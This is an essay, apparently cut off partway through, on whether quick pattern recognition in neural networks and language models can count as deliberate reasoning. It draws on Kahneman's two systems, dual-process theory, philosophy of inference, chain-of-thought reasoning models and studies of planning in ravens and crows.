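# Whether fast pattern recognition in AI systems can amount to deliberate reasoning

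## Fast thinking, slow thinking and the question about machines

Psychologists commonly divide thinking into two kinds, one quick and effortless, the other slow and laborious. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the distinction famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Many people have since applied it to neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, which learn from examples by adjusting many numerical connections. The usual view is that these networks have the quick kind of thinking but lack the slow kind.

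Kahneman liked to explain the difference with two arithmetic problems. The answer to 2 + 2 comes to mind at once, but for nearly everyone the answer to 27 × 14 does not. In *Daniel Kahneman*, a January 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that a procedure comes to mind instead, which the person then has to carry out. One way is to multiply 20 by 14, remember the 280, multiply 7 by 14, and add the 98 to get 378. This takes time and effort, occupies short-term memory, and leaves the person unable to do other things at the same time.

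Kahneman called the first way of thinking System 1 and the second System 2. The labels came from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, whom he credits in *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2003), the article version of his Nobel lecture. There he describes System 1 as fast, automatic, associative and often emotional. It is also governed by habit, which makes it hard to control or change. System 2 is slow, takes one step at a time and is under deliberate control, but it is more flexible and can follow rules.

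He thought effort was the most useful of these features for telling the two apart, partly because experimenters can measure it. People have a limited capacity for mental effort, so two effortful tasks interfere with each other, while an effortless task hardly interferes with anything. For example, how well a driver keeps up a conversation is a decent indicator of how much attention the driving requires at that moment.

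System 2 also checks what System 1 comes up with, but rather loosely. Kahneman illustrates this with a puzzle from his collaborator Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The answer is 5 cents, but almost everyone first thinks of 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. At Princeton, 47 of 93 students gave a wrong answer, as did 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan. These students could certainly do the arithmetic, but they trusted the answer that first came to mind and did not check it.

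Kahneman gave two warnings about his scheme that matter when it is applied to machines. First, he told Fridman that the word "system" is "a bit misleading", though useful. System 1 is easier to understand as a family of activities, or as one way in which ideas come to mind, than as a part of the brain with a job. Second, the border between the two systems is not sharp. In the 2003 article he treats the ease with which a thought comes to mind as a continuum, with some effortful operations demanding more than others. Many researchers now prefer the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processes, which they define more strictly, by whether a process needs working memory (the small store in which a thinker holds and changes items during a task).

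The other warning is that fast thinking can be highly skilled. When Fridman described System 1 as instinctive, Kahneman corrected him, saying that it contains a great deal that people had to learn, such as driving and speaking. A strong chess player immediately sees only strong moves, without a conscious search. Kahneman said that System 1 is, in some sense, better at what it does than System 2 is at its own work. Classing a machine with System 1 therefore doesn't imply that it performs poorly. Kahneman also held that most human thoughts and actions are intuitive in this sense. The writer Sarah Constantin has gone further and hypothesized that deliberation is rare.

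On Kahneman's account, System 2 adds the ability to manipulate ideas, to imagine futures and things that never happened, and to think conditionally. He also attributes doubt to System 2, meaning the awareness that one could think incompatible things about the same matter. Later in 2020, at a public debate on AI, he drew the distinction differently. According to flyingpenguin's *Kahneman Himself Clarifies Thinking Systems 1 and 2*, a blog post about the event, he described System 1 as what happens to you and System 2 as something you do. This description is vivid for people but less helpful for a neural network, where it is unclear who the "you" would be. For machines, the features to look for are the ones an observer can test: intermediate steps, memory and checking.

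### How a language model produces an answer

Most of the argument now concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, sets out the mechanics. A language model works with tokens, units of text that are either whole common words or pieces of rarer ones, so that "highest" might become "high" and "est". Its basic task is to estimate how probable a piece of text is, and it does this one token at a time, using a standard rule of probability:

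P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

Each factor on the right is the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. A network that estimates these factors well can also generate text. The network computes probabilities for the next token, then a program picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

The network first turns each token into a list of numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention mechanism lets each token's numbers draw on those of earlier tokens. This is how a pronoun's numbers can come to include information about the noun it stands for. A second component then refines each token's numbers separately. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 such layers. After the last layer, the network turns the numbers into probabilities for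 the next token. One run through the whole network, producing one token, is called a forward pass.

A standard model has a fixed number of layers, so it uses the same number to produce the next token whether the question was 2 + 2 or 27 × 14, while a person takes longer over the second problem. Answering a question also doesn't change the network's parameters, the numbers set in training. As van Duijn and colleagues stress, anything a model carries over from one call to the next must be in the text it receives.

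For some years this looked like a serious handicap. A standard test was GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level word problems, such as working out how many cookies each person gets if 16 people equally share four trays of two dozen each. When the test was new, GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, got about 15% of the answers right, and making models larger did not fix this weakness.

Changing the prompt did help. In 2022 Wei and colleagues showed a model a few worked examples that included the intermediate steps, and the model then wrote out its own steps, such as 4 × 24 = 96 cookies, 96 / 16 = 6 each. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 16% to 47%. A chain of thought is text like this, which a model writes and reads back before it gives its answer. Kojima and colleagues found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" improved results on many problems even without worked examples. Models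 did better when they had room to write out their steps, even though neither method changed their parameters.

Developers next trained language models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. These are called reasoning models. In the common version, the model attempts problems whose answers a simple program can check. It receives a reward only for correct answers, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make rewarded attempts more likely. Of these models, van Duijn and colleagues discuss DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at greatest length. During training, its chains of thought began to include passages that re-examined an initial approach or tried other methods. No one had programmed this behavior in, and no outside program prompted the model to reconsider.

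People now map the two systems onto two settings of the same product. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate software on a screen, compares models set to answer without reasoning to System 1 and models set to reason at length to System 2. It adds that people shift between the two as a situation demands, while language models do not switch by themselves in the same way. The resemblance is also one of outward behaviour. A long chain of thought is slow and comes in steps, but that alone does not establish that the steps produce the answer.

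### Two views from before reasoning models

None of this existed when Kahneman assessed the field in his January 2020 interview with Fridman. He said deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was more like a product of System 1 than of System 2. It matches patterns and anticipates what comes next, he said, but it cannot reason, so "there is no system two there". He thought it at least as important that the networks had no grasp of causes and no way to represent meaning. He thought translation programs did a very good job without knowing what they were talking about. Until someone solved this, what deep learning could accomplish would be "marvelous and very exciting, but limited."

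This opinion was widely shared, and Kahneman had already told Fortune (2017) that AI was imitating System 1 skills. *Meeting of the Minds* reports that at a conference in New York in February 2020, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, also compared the field's results to System 1 thinking. Kahneman's word "until" implies that he did not consider the limit permanent. In another podcast, CERN's *Fast and slow AI*, he said he found it difficult to imagine anything in the domain of intelligence for which humans would be essential.

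Fridman presented Kahneman with an opposing view, which he attributed to Yann LeCun, another of the field's founders and then chief AI scientist at Facebook. According to Fridman, LeCun expected that System 1 pattern matching would eventually start to look like System 2 without a significant transformation of the architecture. Fridman sided with what he took to be the majority, who expected neural networks to hit a limit. Kahneman sounded surprised that LeCun would go so far. But when Fridman restated the claim more mildly, saying that neural networks would be a huge part of any final answer, Kahneman found that very likely, "because pattern matching is so much of what's going on."

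LeCun's own words were more guarded than the paraphrase. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, recorded the year before, he said there was "no question" that neural networks can be made to reason, since the brain is a network that does, but how to do it remained an open question. He thought a reasoning system would need a working memory and a network that repeatedly consults the memory and works on what it finds. In his view, the transformer, the design that language models use, did not meet this requirement because its fixed number of layers caps the number of steps. Asked whether reasoning might emerge with size, he said it wasn't clear, and that new ideas were needed.

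A chain of thought arguably supplies a version of what he asked for. The written text serves as the memory, and each new forward pass reads it and adds to it, so the number of layers no longer limits the number of steps. LeCun has not drawn that conclusion. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with Manyika, he identifies System Two with planning, which means using an internal model of the world to predict the results of various actions and searching for a sequence that reaches the goal, even in an entirely new situation. He argues that a pure language model does no such search. He grants that some systems do search, by generating many candidate chains and having a second network pick the best, but he no longer counts these as pure language models. A reasoning model of the DeepSeek-R1 type falls somewhere in between, since it can back up and try another route within a single chain,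 without a second network to choose the route. The view that Fridman attributed to LeCun in 2020 is therefore best treated as a separate position, and it may well have held up better than LeCun's actual view.

### Three questions

Kahneman was describing the networks of 2020, while LeCun, as Fridman paraphrased him, was predicting what such networks could become, so the two did not flatly contradict each other. Much of the later argument also confuses claims about what current systems do with claims about what they could become. Defining two terms will help separate these claims. *Quick competence* is the ability to give good answers at once, by recognising patterns, with no intermediate steps written down or held in mind. *Deliberate reasoning* is reaching a conclusion through intermediate steps that the thinker holds, uses, checks and can revise.

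One can then ask three things:

- Is quick competence itself reasoning?
- Is it evidence of reasoning?
- Can reasoning be built out of it?

Whether a reply is reasoning and whether it is evidence of reasoning can have different answers, even in a trivial case. Suppose a baker has sold hundreds of trays of 14 rolls at 27 pence a roll. A customer asks the price of a tray, and the baker says "£3.78" without a pause. The reply is not reasoning, because the baker took no steps and had nothing to check. It is also weak evidence of reasoning, because the baker may have worked the price out on the first day or someone else may have written it on a list, and the quick reply is equally consistent with both. A better test is to raise the price to 29 pence a roll and see whether the baker can work out the new price of a tray.

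Yet if the baker then does work out the new price, each step is quick. The baker sees almost at once that 14 × 30 is 420, and that taking 14 away leaves 406. The calculation as a whole is deliberate because the baker holds the 420 in mind, uses it, and could notice a mistake. So the answers in this case are no, hardly, and yes.

All three questions are harder to answer for a language model. We suppose that the baker's instant reply involves no hidden calculation, but a network with dozens of layers might carry out intermediate steps within a single forward pass that don't show in the output. Whether quick competence is reasoning therefore depends partly on what happens inside the network. The question about evidence is also harder, since a model is trained on far more price lists than any baker has read, and a right answer may have appeared in its training data.

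The baker had help in building reasoning out of quick steps, because school arithmetic comes with a procedure that specifies what to do next and when to stop. Most problems that call for deliberation have no such procedure, so something has to choose the next step and notice when an earlier one was wrong. People who agree about everything else in the baker's case can still disagree about whether more quick pattern recognition is enough to do that.

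## What makes a process deliberate reasoning

People can disagree about whether the same kind of machine has System 1 or System 2 because they judge it by different features. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a handbook for software builders by Haggai Roitman, calls large language models "quintessential System 2 machines", partly because they write one token at a time. Kahneman had found no System 2 in the neural networks of 2020. The models had improved by the time Roitman wrote, but writing one token at a time was not new. It is also poor evidence of deliberation, since a program that printed a telephone directory digit by digit would be just as sequential.

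Identifying deliberate reasoning requires distinguishing the features that make thinking deliberate from those that merely tend to accompany it. Evans and Stanovich (2013) tried to do this for people in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*. Both psychologists had helped build the two-system theory, but by 2013 they preferred the terms "Type 1 and Type 2 processes" because the older labels, "System 1" and "System 2", wrongly suggest that the brain contains exactly two systems.

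### Defining features and correlates

In 1999 Stanovich counted about a dozen theories that divide thinking into two kinds, and by 2004 he had counted 23. Each had its own names for the two kinds. Writers then combined the attributes that these theories gave to each kind into long lists. In the list that Evans and Stanovich give, only two rows define the difference between the two kinds.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
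|---|---|---|
| Defining | Needs no working memory | Needs working memory |
| Defining | Autonomous | Decoupling and mental simulation |
| Correlate | Fast | Slow |
| Correlate | High capacity | Limited capacity |
| Correlate | Parallel | Serial |
| Correlate | Nonconscious | Conscious |
| Correlate | Biased responses | Correct responses |
| Correlate | Tied to context | Abstract |
| Correlate | Automatic | Controlled |
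| Correlate | Associative | Rule-based |
| Correlate | Decides from experience | Decides by weighing consequences |
| Correlate | Independent of cognitive ability | Correlated with cognitive ability |

A process is autonomous if it runs whenever its trigger appears, without needing higher-level control. For example, most adults can't look at a familiar word without reading it. Autonomous processes include inborn mechanisms, conditioned associations, some regulation of emotion, and rules that a person has practiced until they become automatic.

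Decoupling means keeping a supposition separate from what one believes. In an experiment published in 1983, Evans and two colleagues asked people whether arguments like this one were valid: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, and 71% of the participants accepted the argument. Only 10% accepted an argument of the same form which concluded that some millionaires are not rich people. To judge the cigarette argument correctly, a person has to put aside what they know about cigarettes and ask what would follow if the premises were true.

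Later experimenters hurried people through such problems, or made them remember something else at the same time. Logical accuracy fell and the influence of belief grew. Evans and Stanovich point out that if these handicaps only made the task harder, we would expect people to guess at random more often, which would have weakened the influence of belief too. Instead, people more often gave the answer that fit their beliefs, as they would if the handicap had disabled one process and left another working.

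Evans puts more weight on working memory, and Stanovich on decoupling, which means keeping a supposition separate from beliefs about the real world. They regard the two definitions as compatible because a person needs working memory to maintain that separation. That may well be true of people, but a machine could have one without the other, as a pocket calculator does when it stores intermediate results without supposing anything.

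Evans and Stanovich don't include speed among the defining features of Type 2 processing because people can apply a rule in working memory either carefully or hastily. They call this a difference of mode, which comes in degrees and depends partly on personality, and they count even the hasty version as Type 2. They also leave out consciousness because its definition is disputed and because both types of process have conscious and nonconscious aspects. This helps in studying machines, because researchers can ask whether a model deliberates without first settling whether it is conscious.

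Correctness is not a defining feature of deliberate reasoning. Quick answers are often right in what Evans and Stanovich call a benign environment, where a person has had practice with useful cues and nobody is exploiting their reliance on them. A supermarket that arranges its shelves to make people spend more is a hostile environment. Slow thinking can also go wrong. In a well-known puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether every card with an A has a 3 on its back. The answer is A and 7, but only about 10% of people choose it. Many choose A and 3, the cards that the rule mentions, and then deliberate only to defend that first answer, appealing to logic to justify it.

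### When slow thinking steps in

Evans and Stanovich, like Kahneman, favor a theory of default intervention. Type 1 processes quickly supply an answer, which stands unless Type 2 thinking intervenes. Usually it doesn't, because working memory is limited and people save it for problems that are difficult, new and important to them. People who feel sure of a first answer also spend less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

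In 1996 the psychologist Steven Sloman proposed that both kinds of process start on a problem together and each reach a response, with the person resolving any conflict. He noted that people can feel drawn to an answer they know is wrong, just as two lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after one has measured them, and he took such simultaneous contradictory beliefs as a sign of two systems. Evans and Stanovich deny that two types of process must produce such beliefs. In the philosophy dissertation *How Many Minds Do We Need?*, Mugg (2015) argues that the experiments have not shown that people hold them at all.

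Evans and Stanovich also object that if the fast and slow processes ran in parallel, the fast one would have to wait for the slow one before their answers could be compared. People would lose the benefit of a fast process and would use working memory on every trivial question.

Default intervention also doesn't explain how a person knows when to intervene. A common reply is that System 2 monitors System 1 and intervenes when their answers conflict. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, points out that this is circular. System 2 can't detect a conflict until it has worked out its own answer, and by then it is already running. Adding a third system to compare the two answers doesn't help, because it too needs System 2's answer before it can compare them.

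De Neys traces the trouble to an assumption he calls exclusivity, that some answers are available only to deliberation. He rejects it, partly because of experiments in which people who solve problems like the bat and ball often have the right answer from the start. If intuition can suggest both the tempting answer and the correct one, then a clash between two intuitions can set off deliberation. He gives each intuition a strength between 0 and 1, and defines uncertainty as

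U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

Suppose "10 cents" comes to mind with strength 0.9 and "5 cents" with strength 0.3. Then U is 0.4. If the threshold for deliberation is 0.5, the person says 10 cents, perhaps with slight unease. If the strengths are 0.7 and 0.6 instead, U is 0.9 and the person starts to deliberate. Deliberation changes the strengths, for instance by suppressing one answer or finding an argument for the other, and stops when U drops below the threshold. If no answer comes to mind, both strengths are zero, U is 1, and the person has to deliberate.

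This does explain how thinking could start and stop without a supervisor in the head. But the formula is a sketch, as De Neys acknowledges. It gives two weak intuitions the same uncertainty as two strong ones, so he considers multiplying U by the strength of each. When no answer comes to mind, though, the product is zero, so the model would predict no deliberation in exactly the case where De Neys says deliberation is the only option.

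The journal printed 34 commentaries with the article. Dewey argued that exclusivity is still coherent if taken as a claim about which answers people select, rather than which they can generate. Dunn (2023) saw little reason to keep the distinction between intuition and deliberation, and preferred to treat reasoning as a decision that combines several cues. This works well for choosing between answers that are already available, but it is less obvious how combining cues would let someone calculate 27 × 14, where they have to construct the answer.

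De Neys still distinguishes between the processes. An adult simply recalls that 3 × 10 is 30, while an eight-year-old may add 10 and 10 and then another 10. But he denies that only one of these processes can produce the answer 30. If he's right, correct answers in general are as weak a guide to the process behind them as the baker's quick price was.

### Are there really two types?

Other critics doubt that the two types exist. Keren and Schul, in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009), argued that the attributes in the long lists don't reliably occur together. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles* (2011), noted that six attributes with two possible values each allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and that only two of these would occur if the attributes lined up as the theory implies.

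Evans and Stanovich agree that the attributes don't always occur together, but reply that no theorist they know of predicted that they would. The theory requires only one property that every Type 2 process has and every Type 1 process lacks. This successfully defends the definitions, but Mugg argues that it leads to a dilemma. A distinction with one or two defining features may be too thin to explain much about human reasoning, and theorists who want it to explain more tend to bring back the long list of attributes. Mugg instead proposes a single reasoning system that works like a mixing board, with a separate control for each attribute, so thinking can be automatic and rule-based, or controlled and unconscious. Whether or not this is true of people, it is sensible to check a machine for each feature separately rather than infer one from another.

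Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's second objection is that intuitive and deliberate judgments both come from rules of the form "if these cues, then this judgment", and sometimes from the same rule. Someone may automatically favor a tennis player whose name they recognize, or may deliberately use name recognition as a strategy. That strategy predicted Wimbledon winners at least as well as the official rankings did. Visual perception can also follow rules. People see a shaded dot as a bump or a hollow depending on where the shading lies, because the visual system interprets shading as if there were a single light from above. When they turn the page upside down, the bumps look like hollows and the hollows like bumps.

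Evans and Stanovich accept nearly all of this but deny that it matters. They seem right that any process a computer could model can be described as following rules, so intuition and deliberation could both use rules and still work differently. A single mechanism that predicts how people behave both when they decide intuitively and when they deliberate would be a more serious challenge to their view. Forst and Glöckner (2026) make some progress towards finding one in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*.

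The researchers gave 128 people 60 choices between two stocks. For each choice, four experts predicted whether each stock would do well, and the screen showed how often each expert had been right before. The researchers told one group to decide intuitively and as fast as possible, and the other to reflect and take their time. They then compared several models with people's choices, decision times and confidence. Some models were step-by-step rules, such as following the most accurate expert whose predictions for the two stocks differed. Another was a network in which the evidence and the two options strengthen or weaken one another, all at once, until the network settles on one option.

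The reflective group took much longer and made better choices, but was no more likely than the intuitive group to use step-by-step rules. The settling network was the best model for most people in both groups. This is good evidence that taking longer, and feeling that one is deliberating, needn't involve a different kind of process. It is weaker evidence against Evans and Stanovich's definitions, because all the information stayed on the screen, so the task demanded little of memory, and nobody had to reason from a supposition they disbelieved. An experiment with the cigarette argument or mental multiplication would be a harder test for the single mechanism.

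Brain imaging hasn't settled whether intuition and deliberation are separate systems. Evans and Stanovich cite studies in which logical and belief-based answers involve different brain areas. But in *Do Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Rely On Two Distinct Neural Systems?*, Mega, Gigerenzer and Volz (2015) report evidence against separate systems, based on judgments about faces. For machines, what a process does matters more than whether it happens in a separate place.

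### What philosophers require of an inference

While psychologists ask what resources a process uses, philosophers ask when a thinker draws a conclusion *from* something, rather than merely having one thought after another. Paul Boghossian's *What Is Inference?* (2014) gives the example of a gloomy person who thinks "I am having so much fun" and then, by habit, "yet there is so much suffering in the world". The first thought causes the second, but the person hasn't inferred it. Boghossian argues that in a real inference the thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of this, which philosophers call the taking condition.

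Requiring a thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion can lead to an infinite regress, as Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows. The Tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, from which a conclusion Z follows, but doesn't accept Z. Achilles asks him to accept a further statement, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then needs D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on. If taking the premises to support the conclusion means having one more belief, that belief joins the premises, and the thinker still has to get from all of them to the conclusion.

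Boghossian acknowledges this problem and responds by treating taking as following a rule, though he suspects that nobody can analyze rule-following in simpler terms. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer rely on a similar notion when they separate following a rule from merely conforming to one. A falling apple conforms to Newton's laws, while a person who gets up when the alarm rings follows a rule, because they represent the alarm, what it means and the link between the two. The distinction is clear enough for apples and people, but whether a neural network follows a rule in this sense depends on what its internal numbers represent, which is also disputed.

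Cameron Buckner sets a less demanding standard in *Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds* (2019). He defends the view that animals without language can make rational inferences by judging how closely a situation resembles others they know. Such a judgment qualifies if it responds to the features that give the animal reason to act and those features are a good guide in its environment, even if the animal can't state its reasons. He also argues from experiments that animals can be sensitive to how good the match is, which gives them some control over judgments they cannot explain.

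Buckner counts some quick competence as inference, even though it isn't deliberate. Boghossian might agree in part. He gives the example of someone who remembers that it rained last night and immediately concludes that the streets are wet, an inference he places somewhere between System 1 and System 2. So inference can be quick, and the answer to the first of the three questions, whether quick competence is itself reasoning, depends on how much one requires of reasoning. Deliberate reasoning is narrower and has to meet further conditions.

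### Four hard cases

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined an extreme case of competence without thought, a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. When a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. The table would be far too large to build, but the machine would pass as an intelligent speaker for the hour. Block judged it to have the intelligence of a toaster. Evans and Stanovich's definitions support him, since the machine doesn't work out intermediate results or consider hypothetical situations. Block's verdict is harder to reach from Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's theory, because they count the retrieval of stored answers among their rules. They could reply that the machine only conforms to rules without following them, but each entry links an input to an output,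 and it isn't obvious what more they could require.

Suppose a student recites Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The proof shows that multiplying all the primes on any finite list and adding 1 gives a number with a prime factor missing from the list. The recital is slow, serial, conscious, abstract and correct, so it has half of the Type 2 correlates. Yet each line may come only because the line before it brings it to mind. In that case, the student is repeating reasoning that someone else once did. A student who understands the proof can work out, if asked, that subtracting 1 instead of adding it would also work for any list with at least two primes.

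Long multiplication by rote is closer to deliberate reasoning. A child may not know why the second row shifts one place to the left, but must still keep track of the carried digits, use them at the right moment and add the rows. De Neys treats a very similar procedure, for 220 × 30, as a clear case of deliberation because the person must remember the results of earlier steps. Evans would presumably agree. Stanovich's emphasis on supposition fits less well, because the child isn't supposing anything. It's unclear whether the child meets Boghossian's condition, since the child takes each line to follow by the method but accepts the method only on the teacher's authority. This looks like shallow deliberate reasoning, and the case for calling it deliberate is stronger if the child also checks the result.

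The last case comes from the mathematician Henri Poincaré's own life. He was stepping onto an omnibus, thinking about other things, when he realized that the transformations he had used to define a class of functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain at once, carried on with his conversation, and verified the result when he got home. The insight came without deliberate effort, and if there were steps behind it he couldn't report them, but the verification was deliberate. It would be odd to deny that Poincaré reasoned his way to the theorem just because the idea came first, so the insight and the verification should be judged separately. The same applies to a model that guesses an answer and then tests it.

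### Four marks to look for in a machine

Four features do most of the work in these cases, and an observer can test for each of them in a machine:

1. It holds intermediate results and uses them.
2. It keeps suppositions apart from beliefs.
3. It can monitor the process and correct it.
4. It can do all this with unfamiliar content.

An experimenter can test whether a machine uses its intermediate results by changing them. Suppose a model working out 27 × 14 has written that 20 × 14 is 280, and the experimenter changes this to 290. If the model goes on to answer 388, it used the number. If it identifies 290 as a mistake and answers 378, it also corrected the number. If it answers 378 without comment, it may have ignored the step or corrected it without showing the correction, and the experimenter needs another test. Evans would require deliberate reasoning to use intermediate results, at least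 where they occupy working memory. Buckner would not require this for inference, since an animal can judge a resemblance in a single step. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer would deny that using intermediate results marks a separate type of process. In their view, some rules just take more effort to apply than others.

Stanovich cares most about separating suppositions from beliefs. A machine should be able to work out what would follow if cigarettes were not addictive, and still say that they are when later asked what is true. Boghossian would not make this a condition of inference, because a person can infer that the streets are wet from premises they already believe. Buckner would also reject this condition, because many animals would fail it. The ability is still worth testing for, because planning and proof by contradiction depend on it.

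Monitoring is a harder case because De Neys assigns it to the fast system. In his model, an automatic signal of uncertainty starts deliberation, so a machine that detects uncertainty has not yet deliberated. It must also respond to that uncertainty and be able to reach a different answer. Boghossian would say that even this is unnecessary, since a person can draw a conclusion, take the premises to support it, and never reconsider it. That is a fair point about inference, but a thinker who could never revise a step would hardly be deliberating.

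Handling unfamiliar content is more a test of deliberate reasoning than a part of it. People can also deliberate about familiar problems, so Evans and Stanovich would not make novelty a defining feature. They would still expect it to be informative, because Type 1 processes depend so heavily on practice or inborn mechanisms. New content would expose the student who memorized the proof. It would not expose Block's machine, whose table by definition contains every sensible conversation, but any table that someone could actually build would have gaps. Gigerenzer would object to inferring too much from a failure. He holds that every rule, deliberate or intuitive, works only in environments that suit it, so a machine that fails on unfamiliar material may have been reasoning well with a rule that didn't fit.

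## Whether deliberation is rare, and what its rarity would show

Many animals recognize food, faces and danger at a glance, but few seem to work through a problem in steps. If deliberate reasoning is much rarer than this quick competence, a machine that has shown only quick competence may be far from reasoning. The strength of this argument depends on what "rare" means. It could mean that few species deliberate, that people who can deliberate seldom do, or that few machines deliberate. Evidence for one of these claims may have little bearing on the others. For example, people who seldom deliberate may still be able to do so readily when they need to.

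### Constantin's argument

Sarah Constantin brought the three claims together in two blog posts. The 2017 post is mainly about how people spend their days. Drawing on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, Constantin suggests that adults spend most of their waking time effortlessly handling familiar things in familiar ways, and make an effort only when they have to plan or figure something out. For example, a fluent speaker notices a grammatical error without trying, while a beginner has to hunt for it. The psychologist William James thought that nobody could keep up voluntary attention for more than a few seconds at a time, and that what people call concentration is a series of efforts to bring the mind back to the topic.

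People spend even less of the day on explicit, systematic thought than on effortful activity. Mountain climbing takes great effort but not very systematic thought, while writing a proof takes both. Constantin guessed that neural networks were doing the effortless kind of activity, because they were good at what people do effortlessly, such as recognizing patterns and learning movements.

The 2019 post applied this idea to GPT-2, which was then new. OpenAI had published some of the model's better samples, and Constantin found that they all looked normal when skimmed but made much less sense when read attentively. In a mock press release about a herd of unicorns, a scientist names the animals after their "distinctive horn", and the next sentence describes them as four-horned. Constantin concluded that GPT-2 could pass for a human writer only to people reading on autopilot.

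The evidence for this was informal, and some of it doesn't quite fit. A few of Constantin's acquaintances found nothing wrong with the samples even when they were looking for mistakes. Either they were still skimming, or careful reading isn't always enough.

The economist Robin Hanson had made a related claim about human talk in *Better Babblers*. Hanson treats knowing how to write as knowing which word goes best with the previous word, with the previous two, and so on. He calls the simplest of these patterns "low order correlations". People get the very high order ones right only because they understand the concepts behind the words. After eighteen years of grading essays, Hanson thought that the median student mostly learns low order correlations. Most students get an exam question wrong when the usual word associations suggest a different answer from the one the concepts support. Hanson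 calls talk that relies on such associations "babbling", and thinks it accounts for most polite conversation and most inspirational lectures.

Hanson's exam question is a good kind of test because it separates two ways of getting a right answer, as a new price for rolls does with the baker. But it tests understanding, and a student with a poor understanding can deliberate for an hour and still get the answer wrong. So deliberation could be fairly common even if Hanson is right about babbling.

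### From rarity to machines

Neither writer set out the argument from rarity in full, but it seems to go like this:

1. Quick capacities, such as recognizing objects and learning movements, are common.
2. Few of the thinkers that have them also deliberate.
3. So quick capacities are not enough for deliberation.
4. So quick capacities in a machine give little reason to expect deliberation from it.

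Hardly anyone would dispute that quick capacities are common. Kahneman himself likened System 1 to the minds of animals.

The claim that few thinkers deliberate needs more support, and evidence about how people spend their days can't provide it. Constantin's estimate rests on introspection, and it depends on whether one counts minutes or occasions. Working out whether there is time to buy milk before the train leaves takes ten seconds, but a person may make a dozen such calculations a day. Even if people rarely deliberate, they may just be saving their working memory, as Evans and Stanovich hold. Deliberation would then be demanding for people, but not necessarily hard to acquire.

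The argument also cannot start from the claim that few machines deliberate, because whether machines deliberate is the question in dispute. The case that deliberation is rare therefore has to rest on other species.

### Planning in ravens, crows and apes

Researchers often test animals for planning with the "spoon test", in which the animal chooses among several objects, only one of which will later help it solve a problem that isn't in front of it when it chooses. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, gave tests like this to five hand-raised ravens. Ravens don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen wild ones barter, so the birds had no obvious instinct for these tasks.

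In the tool test, the ravens first learned in five trials that a certain stone opened a box of food. The next day they saw the box but had no stone. An hour later, in a different place, they could choose between the stone and three useless objects, and the box came back 15 minutes after that. On average the birds chose the stone and later used it in 11 of 14 trials. In the bartering test, they had to choose a token that they could later exchange with a person for food. They chose it 143 times out of 144 and exchanged about 78% of the tokens they had taken. They also did well when the wait was 17 hours.

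The researchers then added a piece of food to the tray, and the ravens could eat it immediately. The birds still chose the tool or token about 73% of the time, to get better food 15 minutes later. When the better food was closer in both time and space, they chose the tool or token every time. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that if the birds had simply come to like these objects, the distance to the reward would have made no difference.

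Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) set out the main sceptical reply in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*. The stone had brought the ravens food before and the other objects had not, so the ravens may have chosen it for its past value without thinking about the future. An experiment with children shows that this is a real possibility. The children saw a problem and then chose between two highly valued objects, only one of which would solve it. Those under five chose at random, though they remembered the problem. In an ordinary spoon test, where only one object has any value, the same children could have passed without planning.

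The sceptical reply also applies to apes. *Great apes can defer exchange*, a study in which chimpanzees and orangutans kept tokens to trade later, acknowledges that the apes may have picked the tokens because they had so often been rewarded for it in training. The ravens had 35 training trials with their token, so their bartering results have the same weakness. The effect of distance is harder to explain away, but in that experiment the ravens walked past the box or the trading partner just before they chose, which may by itself have made the stone or token more attractive.

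Boeckle's team, which included researchers from both sides of this dispute, designed a stricter test. New Caledonian crows learned to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform and a hook with a food dispenser. A crow saw one of these devices for a minute, with food in it, and then moved to the next compartment. Five minutes later it could choose one of five objects, and ten minutes after that it could return to the device. The crows learned this routine with only the tube, so they had the most reason to prefer the stick. In the test, the experimenters alternated between the platform and the dispenser, and the stick was useless for both. A crow choosing at random would get two trials in ten right. Three of the four crows got nine, seven and seven right, and the fourth got three.

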